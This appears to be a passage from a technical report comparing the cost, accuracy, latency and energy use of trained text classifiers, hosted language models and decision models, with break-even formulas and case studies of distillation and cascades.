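| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | DistilBERT | 99.40 | 0.13 s | $7 |
| | GPT-4o | 96.12 | 0.41 s | $463 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.83 | 1.13 s | $752 |

Valdes Gonzalez describes the encoders as one to two orders of magnitude cheaper and faster than the large models. The measurements support this for cost, with the large models costing 25 to 107 times as much in the table, but not for speed. On the three tasks with shorter texts, GPT-4o took two to three times as long as the best encoder, and Claude took eight to nine times as long. On the long film reviews, GPT-4o was faster than both RoBERTa and BERT. The encoders' response times were more predictable, though. On AG News, the slowest 1% of Claude's answers took more than 4.5 seconds, compared with about half a second for the encoders.

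Worked examples in the prompt had mixed effects. On SST-2, they raised Claude's F1 to 94.41, level with BERT, but also raised its cost from $327 to $600. On AG News, they nearly tripled the cost and lowered the F1 by 0.8 points.

The costs in the table leave out training and labelling. Training was cheap, because the best version of every encoder had seen the training texts only once, which took between 2 and 53 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Labelling costs much more. At the 400 dollars per 1,000 labels estimated earlier for short, clear messages, even the smallest of these training sets would cost 10,000 dollars to label. A company might manage with far fewer labels, since Pecher and colleagues' encoders needed only about 40 examples to overtake zero-shot prompting on DBPedia, but its classifier would then be less accurate.

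Valdes Gonzalez combines the three measures by dividing F1 by cost and reducing the result for slow answers. DistilBERT scores highest on every task. However, the score can reward very bad classifiers. A program that calls every film review positive has a macro F1 of about 0.33 on IMDB and costs almost nothing to run, so it would score higher than every model in the study.

On IMDB, GPT-4o made about 12,700 fewer mistakes per million reviews than RoBERTa and cost 810 dollars more, or 6.4 cents per avoided mistake. A company that loses more than 6.4 cents on a misclassified review would have been better off with GPT-4o, even before counting the cost of RoBERTa's 25,000 training labels.

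### Energy per decision

Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell made the first broad comparison of the energy that models use after training, in *Power Hungry Processing* (2023). They ran 88 models on ten kinds of task, sending 1,000 requests at a time to a machine with A100 processors. Models built for text classification used an average of 0.002 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 texts, about a tenth of a smartphone charge, while image generators used 2.9 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 requests. They also tested eight general models of the time, from the Flan-T5 and BLOOMz families, on text classification and two other tasks. These used orders of magnitude more energy than the task-specific models, even after adjusting for differences in size.

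Zschache and Hartwig (2025), of the German Environment Agency, measured both energy use and accuracy in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*. Their main task was to sort 378 public statements about where Germany should store its high-level radioactive waste into 14 categories, so that each statement reaches the right department. They used half the statements for training and half for testing, and repeated the experiment with ten random splits.

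The simple classifiers were logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Each used word counts, short character sequences or sentence embeddings. The language models were open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, and their prompt listed only the names of the categories. All of them ran on a machine with H100 processors, with software that recorded the power use. The study gives the energy for a whole test run, and dividing by the 189 test texts gives these figures per decision:

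| Model | Accuracy | Energy per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on character sequences | 41% | under 0.0001 Wh |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | 57% | 0.0006 Wh |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45% | 0.03 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 0.26 Wh |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51% | 0.26 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Llama 70B (reasons before answering) | 46% | 3.7 Wh |

The best language model used about 400 times as much energy as the best simple classifier and made more mistakes. The category names probably contributed to those mistakes. They include "geoWK" and "application of geoWK", and a model given only these names has little basis for deciding which statements belong in which category.

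Zschache and Hartwig repeated the test on four public datasets with 200 training texts each. At least one language model beat every simple classifier on each dataset, by 2 points on emotions, 5 on news topics, 12 on film reviews and 25 on star ratings for Yelp reviews. The researchers note that the language models may have seen these datasets during pretraining, which is much less likely for the German statements. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 1% on news topics, where guessing would score about 25%, so its answers probably did not match the label names.

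The choice of hardware can double the energy a model uses. When giving one-word answers, Llama 3.1 8B used about half as much energy on older or smaller processors (V100 and A30) as on an H100. For the reasoning models, which write much more text, the H100 was usually more efficient. Spreading a 70-billion-parameter model over two machines nearly doubled its energy use.

On a given machine, energy rose almost exactly in line with running time. For the H100 machine, the relationship was roughly

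energy in Wh ≈ (0.1 + 0.09 × number of processors) × seconds

so a company can estimate its energy use with a stopwatch. *This Is Taking Too Long* applies the same idea to hosted models and finds that response times allow rough estimates (2026) of the energy behind them.

The energy figures for the simple classifiers are rough. The software read the power only every 15 seconds, and these classifiers finished all 189 texts in under 3 seconds. It also estimated processor energy from the chip's rated maximum power, which probably overstates how much energy the simple classifiers used.

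Zschache and Hartwig left out the energy for training, but a small classifier needs very little. *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection* (2026) describes a classifier that finds errors in programs that run on many computers at once. Training it took 24.4 Wh, and classifying 1,000 tokens of code takes about 0.007 Wh. The paper cites an estimate of 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o query with 300 tokens of output, so the training used about as much energy as 60 such queries. A query that returns only a label would use less, but the classifier would still save more energy than its training used within a few hundred or a few thousand decisions.

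Electricity accounts for little of the price of the strongest hosted models. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, Qwen 2.5 72B would use 4 cents of electricity per 1,000 decisions, while GPT-6.2 Sol costs 68 cents. Electricity matters more for decision models. At a price of 0.9 cents per 1,000 decisions, the electricity would cost more than the price if each decision took more than 0.06 Wh. That is twice what the 7-billion-parameter model used and a quarter of what the 72-billion-parameter model used, although commercial servers need less energy per request because they handle many at once.

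### Prices in November 2026

Weisser and Lukassen recorded what each vendor billed and how long it took to answer in their churn test on 19 November 2026. These are the results for some of the systems:

| System | List price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per 1,000 decisions | Median response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 / $10.00 | $1.164 | 1.09 s |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 / $10.00 | $0.684 | 1.50 s |
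| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.058 | 0.95 s |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.033 | 1.51 s |
| HeyGen Decision 1 | $0.14 / free | $0.047 | 0.35 s |
| TypeSafe Jev 1.14 | $0.042 / free | $0.019 | 0.26 s |
| Liquid AI d1.2-ultra | $0.042 / free | $0.009 | 0.30 s |
| Microsoft-Decision-1.1 | $0.042 / free | $0.009 | 0.38 s |
| Perplexity Decider V1.3 | free | $0 | 0.41 s |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | own laptop | – | 0.009 s |

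List prices are a poor guide to actual cost. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol have the same list price, but Claude cost 70% more for the same messages. Jev cost twice as much as d1.2-ultra, although both are priced at 4.2 cents per million tokens. Judging by the bills, Jev used about 450 tokens per decision and d1.2-ultra about 210, probably because vendors split text into tokens differently and add different amounts of formatting.

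Request length matters even more. *What Is Jev?* (Karo, 2026) reports a measured cost of 0.0126 cents for a Jev request with four questions, or about 3,000 tokens. That is almost seven times the cost of a churn decision.

GPT-6.2 Sol cost 36 times as much as Jev on churn, while TypeSafe advertises a factor of 444 on its home page. The price gap is much narrower for small language models. GPT-6 Luna cost less than twice as much as Jev, but took almost six times as long to answer.

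Nobody outside the vendors knows whether these prices cover the cost of running the models. Jev's list price was the same in November as at its launch in September. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), published at the launch, TypeSafe's founder concedes that the company can't prove the price is unsubsidised, but expects it to fall. Google Cloud doubled its prices for Gemini 4 Argon on 1 December 2026, when a promotion ended, from 2 to 4 dollars per million input tokens and from 10 to 20 dollars per million output tokens.

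### The break-even volume

Suppose a company expects to classify N messages over the life of its system. The comparison depends on six quantities:

- F is the fixed cost of the bespoke classifier in dollars, which covers labelling, training and setting it up. It includes only what the company wouldn't also spend on the zero-shot model, so the test set doesn't count.
- p is the price of one zero-shot decision.
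- c is the cost of running the bespoke classifier for one decision.
- e_z is the share of messages that the zero-shot model gets wrong.
- e_b is the share that the bespoke classifier gets wrong.
- L is the average loss from one wrong decision.

Over N messages, the zero-shot model costs N × (p + e_z × L) and the bespoke classifier costs F + N × (c + e_b × L). The two totals are equal at the break-even volume:

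N* = F / (p − c + (e_z − e_b) × L)

The denominator is what the bespoke classifier saves on each message in fees and the cost of mistakes. If it is zero or negative, the classifier never pays for itself.

Suppose F is 5,000 dollars and c is zero. The 5,000 dollars would pay for 2,500 short training messages at 400 dollars per 1,000 and 50 hours of a developer's time at 80 dollars an hour. The table shows the break-even volume for four zero-shot prices. In the last two columns, the bespoke classifier makes two fewer mistakes per 100 messages.

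| Zero-shot model | Equal accuracy | 2 points fewer errors, $0.05 per error | 2 points fewer errors, $1 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.3 million | 2.3 million | 236,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 7.3 million | 3.0 million | 242,000 |
| Jev 1.14 | 263 million | 4.9 million | 250,000 |
| d1.2-ultra | 556 million | 5.0 million | 250,000 |

If accuracy is equal, whether a bespoke classifier pays for itself depends mainly on the price of the rented model. The operator of a chatbot that receives a million messages a month would recover the classifier's $5,000 cost in about seven months if the alternative were GPT-6.2 Sol, but in 46 years if it were d1.2-ultra.

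If the bespoke classifier's error rate is two percentage points lower and each error costs 5 cents, it saves 0.1 cents per message, about a hundred times the price of d1.2-ultra. The break-even volume then falls from 556 million messages to 5 million, and this figure would barely change if d1.2-ultra were free. Five cents is a low estimate for most mistakes, since it buys less than five seconds of work from someone who earns 40 dollars an hour. At a dollar per mistake, or 90 seconds of that person's time, the break-even volume is about 250,000 messages in all four rows.

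Setting c to zero is reasonable for a word-count classifier, which took less than a thousandth of a second per message on Weisser and Lukassen's laptop. It is less reasonable for a fine-tuned encoder. Valdes Gonzalez measured running costs of 0.5 to 3.3 cents per 1,000 texts, in the same range as Jev and d1.2-ultra. DistilBERT cost 0.5 cents per 1,000 on short phrases, so it would save only about 0.4 cents per 1,000 messages against d1.2-ultra, and the break-even volume at equal accuracy would rise to about 1.3 billion messages. Lower running costs were a strong argument for small models over GPT-4o, but they are a weak argument for small models over the cheapest decision models.

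A company can also use the formula to decide how many labels to buy. In the invented learning curve from the discussion of crossover points, a two-label classifier's error is n^(−0.5) + 0.05, where n is the number of examples per label. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 labelled messages lowers the error from 9.5% to 8.2% and costs 400 dollars. At 5 cents per mistake, the extra labels pay for themselves after about 600,000 messages. The next 1,000 labels lower the error by 0.6 points and pay for themselves after about 1.4 million messages.

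### Different kinds of mistakes

A single value for L is misleading when a missed cancellation costs far more than a false alarm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages announce a cancellation, a missed one costs 5 dollars in lost business, and a false alarm costs 50 cents of staff time. If a zero-shot model misses 2 cancellations and raises 8 false alarms, its mistakes cost 14 dollars. If a bespoke classifier misses 6 and raises 4 false alarms, its mistakes cost 32 dollars. Both make 10 mistakes, so their accuracy is identical, but the bespoke classifier's mistakes cost 18 dollars more. Classifying the 1,000 messages costs only 1.16 dollars even with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

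The example is realistic for rare labels, which trained encoders often fail to learn. A company should therefore put its own costs for each kind of mistake into the formula instead of the overall error rate.

### When the zero-shot model is more accurate

If the zero-shot model makes fewer mistakes, a bespoke classifier can still pay, but only if mistakes are cheap. The loss per mistake has to stay below

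L < (p − c) / (e_b − e_z)

If the bespoke classifier costs nothing to run but makes two more mistakes per 100 messages than the model it replaces, it can save money compared with GPT-6.2 Sol only when each mistake costs less than 3.4 cents. Compared with d1.2-ultra, the limit is 0.05 cents. Above these limits, the bespoke classifier doesn't pay at any volume, because every message adds to the loss.

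The churn company is probably in this position, because its decision model is already right on almost every message, and a trained classifier would have to beat that. A bank with 77 kinds of request is in a different position, because fine-tuned DeBERTa was 13 points more accurate than Jev there. At 5 cents per mistake, that saves 0.65 cents per message, so a $5,000 classifier pays for itself after about 770,000 messages.

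### Upkeep and idle machines

In the formula, F is a single payment, but a bespoke classifier also needs regular upkeep. Suppose the company spends 200 dollars a month labeling 500 new messages and 400 dollars on five hours of a developer's time for retraining and testing. With a million messages a month and equal accuracy, the classifier saves 684 dollars a month in fees compared with GPT-6.2 Sol but costs 600 in upkeep. At the remaining 84 dollars a month, repaying the original 5,000 takes five years, compared with seven months without upkeep. Adding a new category can cost even more, because staff may have to label hundreds of messages for it and recheck old ones.

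Running costs also depend on how busy the machine is. Valdes Gonzalez's formula counts only the seconds when an encoder is working. At the same rates, a machine that runs all month costs about 137 dollars. In a month it could classify 17.6 million short phrases with BERT, at 0.8 cents per 1,000. If it receives only 100,000, each 1,000 cost 1.37 dollars, more than with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Services such as Cloud Run can switch the machine off between requests, but the first request after a pause must then wait for it to start. Valdes Gonzalez's response times leave out this delay.

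### Privacy, speed and reasoning

Some companies cannot send customers' messages to an outside vendor. They can train a classifier or run an open-weight model on their own machines, so p becomes the cost of that hardware. That cost can be high for a large model, since the 70-billion-parameter models in Zschache and Hartwig's tests needed at least two H100 processors. Smaller open models may be enough, since Qwen3.8-27B came close to the closed language models on churn.

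Response time can rule out an option whatever its price. A chatbot can usually wait half a second, which is about how long the leading decision models take. Their median response times were 0.26 to 0.60 seconds, compared with 0.95 to 1.51 seconds for the closed language models. Some requests take much longer than the median. The decision model Solar Decide had a median of 1.3 seconds, but one request in twenty took 7.5 seconds or more. A system that has to decide within a few hundredths of a second needs a small model on its own machine, because all of these services are too slow once the trip over the network is included.

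The prices in the table also assume that the language models answer directly, as they did in the churn test. If GPT-6.2 Sol wrote 500 tokens of reasoning per message, the cost per 1,000 decisions would rise from 0.68 to 5.68 dollars, and the break-even volume at equal accuracy would fall from 7.3 million to about 880,000. Reasoning doesn't always help with classification. In Zschache and Hartwig's test on the German statements, the reasoning version of Llama 70B used 14 times as much energy as the ordinary version and was 2 points less accurate.

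### When the vendor changes the model

A company that rents a model also depends on the vendor's schedule. Doubleword, which sells access to hosted models, had shut down some older models by 30 October 2026, according to its *Models & Pricing*, and customers still using them had to switch to a replacement. TypeSafe AI's *Jev* announced version 1.14 about a month after the first release. A new version can be more accurate overall and still give different answers on one company's messages, and a probability threshold set for the old version may no longer be right.

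Running a 500-message test set through the new version costs less than a dollar, but a developer has to spend hours examining the results and setting new thresholds after every change. Fine-tuned encoders and downloaded open-weight models don't change until the company changes them, so the company can reproduce an old decision or go back to an earlier version. Valdes Gonzalez considers this a strong reason to prefer encoders where auditors may ask how a system reached a decision.

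## Using a large model to train a small one or to take its hard cases

A company can combine a cheap small model with a capable large one through distillation or a cascade. In distillation, the large model labels a sample of texts, which replaces most of the human labelling, and a small model trained on those labels then classifies everything. In a cascade, the small model classifies every text first and passes those with low-confidence predictions to a larger model or a person, which limits how often the company pays for the large model.

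### A web filter trained on machine labels

Developers of language models train them on web pages and want to keep only the good ones. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a filter that picks educational pages out of FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text. Its makers built the filter in four steps:

1. They had the open-weight language model Llama 3 70B score 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt told it to focus on school-level knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research papers.
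2. They trained a small model on 410,000 of these scores. A BERT-type encoder turned each page into a vector, and training set only the weights of a linear formula that turns the vector into a score. The encoder itself stayed unchanged.
3. They compared the small model with Llama on the other 50,000 pages and decided to keep pages with a score of at least 3. At that threshold, the small model's F1 was 82%, with Llama's scores counted as correct.
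4. They ran the small model on all 15 trillion tokens, which took 6,000 hours on H100 processors. The result, FineWeb-Edu, contains 1.3 trillion tokens.

If an H100 costs 2.50 dollars an hour, the last step cost about 15,000 dollars. The cheapest paid decision models in the churn test cost 4.2 cents per million tokens, so running them on the same text would cost 630,000 dollars. Having people label 460,000 pages would have cost about 780,000 dollars, at the 1,700 dollars per 1,000 long texts estimated earlier.

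An F1 of 82% measures only how well the small model imitates Llama. The makers therefore also trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of the filtered text and compared it with one trained on the unfiltered text. The model trained on filtered text scored 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and the other scored 46%. The filter was useful for this purpose even though it disagreed with Llama on many pages.

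*LittleLearner* (2026) used the same approach to build a stricter filter that keeps only primary-school material. It estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with a large model would cost about $46 million at Gemini Flash prices. That is $35 per million tokens of text, so the estimate probably includes long instructions or written reasoning for every page.

### Distillation in company systems

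Walmart uses a distilled model to rank products for rare search queries. For the query "apple iphone 14 pro max", the phone itself is a full match, an iPhone 14 Pro is a partial match, and a case is irrelevant. In *Knowledge Distillation for Enhancing Walmart E-commerce Search Relevance Using Large Language Models*, Shang, Vo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 6 million pairs of queries and products that people had rated. They used it to label up to 170 million more pairs from the search logs, then trained a BERT model with 110 million parameters on those labels. The table shows how many more relevant products each model finds than Walmart's previous BERT model when each is set so that 95% of the products it accepts are relevant.

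| Model | Labels it trained on | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (the teacher) | 6 million human | 13.3% |
| BERT | 10 million human | 10.0% |
| BERT | the same, then 50 million from Mistral | 12.6% |
| BERT | the same, then 110 million from Mistral | 13.3% |
| BERT | the same, then 170 million from Mistral | 12.8% |

The small model matched a teacher more than 60 times its size, but most of the gain came from training on human labels. The machine labels added about three points. Walmart put the small model into production in October 2024. In a two-week test on live traffic, the rate at which visitors added products to their carts rose by 1.2%.

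Other shopping platforms also train the teacher on their own data first. Meituan's search has to judge hundreds of millions of pairs a day. Xia, Ji and colleagues explain in *From Reasoning LLMs to BERT* (2025) that a general language model doesn't know the platform's services and business rules, so they taught the model both before it labelled anything. According to *K-CARE* (2026), JD.com uses a BERT model trained on labels from an 8-billion-parameter model, and this cut the response time to about a tenth.

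Developers can also train a small model on a prompted model's decisions. Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, describes software for home-care agencies that asks GPT-5.4-nano whether to offer a shift to a given caregiver, up to 1,000 times per shift. The developers first worked out the rule in the prompt. An early version approved only 2 of 49 caregivers because it treated minor notes in their profiles as reasons to reject them, and changing one line raised the number to 40. Training a new model for every such change would have taken days or weeks. Once the prompt was stable, Wang fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on 11,621 recorded decisions and had a professional scheduler judge a sample of both models' decisions without knowing which model had made each one.

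| | GPT-5.4-nano (the teacher) | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the scheduler | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| Approves caregivers the scheduler would reject | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Rejects caregivers the scheduler would approve | 9.8% | 2.4% |
| Median response | 7.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Cost per 1,000 decisions | $1.90 to $7.70 | $0.19 to $0.38 |

The lower cost assumes the processor is always busy, and the small model had not yet made live decisions when the paper appeared in October 2026.

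### Which errors the small model inherits

A small model can be more accurate than its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random. If a teacher mislabels two of ten nearly identical messages, the small model learns that the right label has an 80% probability for such messages and labels all ten correctly. A large model's answers can vary even on the same prompt. When Wang sent GPT-5.4-nano 150 of its earlier prompts again, it gave the same answer only 72.7% of the time.

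Consistent mistakes in the teacher's labels do not cancel out. In the Swisscom collection, annotators counted interest in another operator as a warning of churn. If the prompt leaves out this convention and the teacher labels every such message "not churn", the small model learns to do the same.

Wang's figures suggest that Qwen and GPT gave the same wrong answer on roughly 70 of 880 test decisions. Qwen agreed with the scheduler on 88.8% of the decisions, so it made about 99 errors. The two models disagreed on 77 decisions, and the scheduler sided with Qwen on 48 and with GPT on 29. Taking those 29 from Qwen's 99 errors leaves about 70 that GPT shared. Some of these were probably hard cases that Qwen would have got wrong with any teacher, and another scheduler might have judged some differently.

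Comparing a small model only with its teacher hides such errors. Qwen approved 23.2% of the caregivers GPT had rejected, but GPT itself approved 21.8% of them when asked again, so the small model looked about as lenient as its teacher. The difference appeared only in the scheduler's judgements.

The FineWeb-Edu filter has a similar problem. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information. The filter's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% to 7% of the pages went from failing to passing. Three people, all students, then rated 100 pages by the criteria in the original prompt. Their scores were on average 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer version of the teacher, so the filter's scores are too high partly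 because of the labels it was trained on. The gap may be smaller for ordinary pages, because the researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

### Finding and correcting the teacher's errors

A few hundred human labels can show where a teacher model makes mistakes. Suppose a large model labels 100,000 chatbot messages and marks 2,000 of them as churn. Staff then check 200 of the messages marked as churn and 200 of the others.

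| Teacher's label | Messages | Checked | Wrong | Estimated errors in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 2,000 | 200 | 40 | 400 |
| Not churn | 98,000 | 200 | 4 | 1,960 |

The "not churn" labels look excellent, at 98% accuracy, but the teacher has probably missed more cancellations than the 1,600 it found. The estimate of 1,960 missed cancellations is rough, because 4 errors in a sample of 200 could come from a true error rate between 0.5% and 5%, or about 500 to 5,000 messages. The company would have to check more of the "not churn" messages to narrow the range. Sampling each group separately still helps, because a random 400 of the 100,000 messages would include only about 8 that the teacher labeled churn.

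The fix depends on the kind of error. If most of the missed messages follow one pattern, the company can add the missing convention to the prompt and label the sample again with GPT-6.2 Sol, which would cost about 68 dollars at the model's price in the churn test. If the convention is hard to put into words, the company can train the small model further on the human labels.

A company can also remove labels that break a known rule. Wang deleted recorded rejections when the teacher's reasoning named no serious conflict. Moving the threshold works when a teacher scores everything too high by about the same amount. It works less well when the teacher favours a particular style. For example, about 1% of the pages in Wikipedia style passed the FineWeb-Edu filter even with a threshold of 4.

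Distillation also requires a provider whose contract allows customers to train models on its outputs.

### What a cascade costs

In a cascade, the small model reads every text and the larger one reads only the share q that the small model passes on. The expected cost per text is

cost = c_small + q × c_large

A cascade is cheaper than the large model alone if q is below 1 − c_small/c_large. The table uses the prices from the previous section and assumes that the small model passes on 10% of the texts. The person in the last row needs 15 seconds per message and costs 40 dollars an hour.

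| First stage | Second stage | Cascade, per 1,000 texts | Second stage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT ($0.005) | GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.073 | $0.684 |
| Jev 1.14 ($0.019) | GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.087 | $0.684 |
| DistilBERT ($0.005) | d1.2-ultra | $0.006 | $0.009 |
| d1.2-ultra ($0.009) | A person | $16.68 | $166.67 |

A cascade that uses a cheap decision model as its second stage saves a third of a cent per 1,000 texts, which hardly justifies building it. If a person handles the second stage instead, the price of the first model is irrelevant and almost the whole cost depends on q.

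How small q can be depends on how well the small model's confidence predicts its errors. Suppose it gets 1,000 of 10,000 messages wrong, and the large model gets 3% of any group of messages wrong. If the 1,000 messages with the lowest confidence include 700 of the small model's errors, passing them on leaves 300 of its errors and adds 30 from the large model, so accuracy is 96.7%. If confidence is unrelated to errors, those 1,000 messages include only 100 errors, and accuracy is 90.7%. To reach 96.7%, the company would then have to pass on 96% of all messages, which with DistilBERT and GPT-6.2 Sol would cost 66 cents per 1,000 messages instead of 7.

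### Trained classifiers backed by a language model

Walmart's cascade in *Best of Both Worlds* sorts survey answers into 16 topics. A RoBERTa encoder trained on 21,000 labelled answers classifies every answer, and GPT-3.5 reclassifies those on which RoBERTa's confidence is below 0.5. On about 10,000 answers, the F1 was 96% for RoBERTa alone, at best 83% for GPT-3.5 alone, and 97.5% for the cascade, at 4.4% of the inference cost of GPT-3.5 alone.

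GPT-3.5 improved the result, although it was much weaker than RoBERTa overall, because it only had to be more accurate on the answers that were hard for RoBERTa. If GPT-3.5 received 4.4% of the answers and F1 is treated as accuracy, a gain of 1.5 points means that its accuracy on those answers was about 34 percentage points higher than RoBERTa's, for example 70% instead of 36%.

The saving in dollars is tiny. GPT-3.5 cost between 3.40 and 44 dollars for all 10,000 answers, depending on how many went into one prompt and whether the prompt included worked examples. The 4.4% also leaves out the human labels for RoBERTa, which cost an estimated 11,000 dollars. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, and a current language model would probably do better on the hard answers, but it might also come close enough to RoBERTa to make the 21,000 labels unnecessary.

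Arora, Jain and Merugu at Amazon had tested a similar design for chatbot requests two years earlier, in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024). They fine-tuned a sentence encoder and paired it with Claude 3 Haiku. To measure uncertainty, they ran the encoder up to 20 times on each request with random parts of the network switched off, and they sent the request to Claude if the answers varied a lot.

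| Test data | Encoder alone | Cascade | Claude 3 Haiku alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 over six datasets | 0.658 | 0.697 | 0.736 |
| Requests to a fantasy-sports app (Powerplay11) | 0.639 | 0.690 | 0.646 |
| Forum questions, with training data from a shopping assistant | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.619 |

The cascade took 1.3 seconds per request on average, compared with 2.3 for Claude alone. Without the forum questions, the cascace came within two points of Claude. The encoder had not seen text like the forum questions in training. It made many more mistakes on them but didn't become uncertain enough to pass them to Claude, so the cascade closed only a sixth of the gap between the encoder and Claude. A company's cascade may therefore fail when customers start to write about something new.

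In a more recent test, the weaker model again improved the combined result. *When to Call an LLM* (Udayagiri, Chouhan and colleagues, 2026), from the contact-centre company Five9, describes a cascade in which a set of small classifiers passes some utterances to GPT-4o mini to recognise emotions in conversations. On one dataset the small classifiers had an F1 of 0.595 and GPT-4o mini 0.536, and the cascade reached 0.620 by passing on 19% of the utterances. On the other two datasets, where GPT-4o mini was the stronger model, the cascade beat it by about 0.01 while passing on 41% and 59%. These margins are probably too high, because the researchers chose each threshold on the test data, and one of them could be due to chance.

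### When a hard text is hard for both models

The worked example assumed that the large model is equally accurate on every text. In practice, texts that confuse a small model often confuse a large one too. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, gives a formula for the effect. Let π₁ and π₂ be the accuracy of the small and the large model. A₁ is the probability that the small model's confidence is higher on a random text it gets right than on one it gets wrong, so 0.5 means that the confidence is useless. A₂ is the same probability for the texts that the large model gets right and wrong, still using the small model's confidence. Averaged over all possible values of q, a cascade's gain in accuracy over passing on random texts is

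gain = π₁(1 − π₁)(A₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(A₂ − ½)

If the small model is 80% accurate, the large model is 90% accurate and A₁ is 0.85, the gain is 5.6 points when the small model's confidence is unrelated to the large model's errors (A₂ = 0.5). The gain falls to 2.5 points when the same texts are hard for both models (A₂ = 0.85). A small model's confidence can therefore predict that model's errors well but be a poor guide to where the large model would help.

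Bouchard also tested cascades of up to five models on questions about knowledge, mathematics and programming. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model gave no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the rest.

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested cascades with models from 2025 and 2026. The task was to judge whether a student's explanation in a maths conversation meets a criterion, and three experts had rated each of the 2,100 cases. Both models in each pair were prompted to do the task, and the small one also output a confidence level. The table shows agreement with the experts as kappa (1 is perfect). The cascade costs are calculated with the formula above.

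| Small and large model | A₁ | Passed on | Kappa: small, cascade, large | Cost per 1,000: cascade, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.86 | 7% | 0.78, 0.80, 0.82 | $2.30, $9.49 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 47% | 0.68, 0.76, 0.77 | $3.53, $6.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 13% | 0.74, 0.78, 0.81 | $1.09, $5.59 |

Claude Haiku's confidence was the most informative, and sending 7% of its cases to Opus brought it close to Opus's performance at a quarter of the cost. GPT-5.4-nano passed on too many cases, almost half. Gemini Flash-Lite gave only three levels of confidence, nearly always close to certain, and no threshold made its cascade match Gemini Pro. Even Opus had a kappa of only 0.47 on the cases that Haiku passed on, compared with 0.21 for Haiku.

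The saving also depends on how much better the large model is. In *JevCascade*, Li and Chen (2026) built cascades from three sizes of the open decision model Kev. On news topics, where the smallest version was almost as accurate as the largest, the cascade matched the largest and cost 4% more than running the smallest alone. On ARC, the smallest version scored 62% and the largest 94%, and matching the largest cost almost six times as much as running the smallest.

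### Costs and errors that a cascade can hide

Many systems ask several questions about each text, and q then has to count texts rather than answers. *TypedBench* (2026) had the encoder Laya answer eight questions about each of 500 emails and passed its uncertain answers to a hosted decision model. At a threshold of 0.5, Laya passed on 9% of its answers, but these came from 66% of the emails. At 0.7, every email needed a hosted request, and a request with one question cost 41% as much as one with all eight. The cascade at 0.7 was 85.8% accurate, against 99.8% for the hosted model alone.

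In some cascades, most of the material never reaches the large model. TikTok's moderation system, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Filter-And-Refine*, first compares each new video with a collection of known high-risk videos. It drops the 97.5% that are least similar and sends the rest to a fine-tuned model with about 7 billion parameters that can process images. In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted on 41% more videos than before, and its precision rose by 19%. TikTok puts the computing cost at 1.5% of running the large model on everything, although running it on 2.5% of the videos would cost at least 2.5% as much if every video costs the same to process.

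TikTok tested only on videos that had passed the first stage, so the results don't show how many violations that stage drops. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss some. To measure how many, people would have to check a random sample of the dropped videos, and the sample has to be large if violations are rare. If they checked 3,000 and found none, the violation rate among dropped videos could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, the first stage would miss about 97,500 violations in every 100 million new videos.

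## Cases in which one kind of model replaced the other

General language models overtook large specialised language models in finance and medicine in 2023. Since September 2026, companies have been moving quick decisions from general language models to decision models. Small classifiers trained on many of a company's own labels have been harder to replace than the large specialised models. Much of the evidence on recent replacements comes from companies that sell one of the models, and some of it is based on a few dozen test cases.

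### General models that overtook specialists

In March 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model it had trained from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks earlier. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's results with Bloomberg's published scores. In classifying the sentiment of financial news sentences, BloombergGPT had an F1 of 0.51 with five worked examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 had 0.83 with none. BloombergGPT was slightly better at finding the names of people, companies and places. GPT-4's lead on sentiment is probably explained in part by instruction tuning, which BloombergGPT had not had.

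A small classifier can still beat a general model on sentences from the same collection, as DeBERTa did against Jev in Iqbal and colleagues' experiments.

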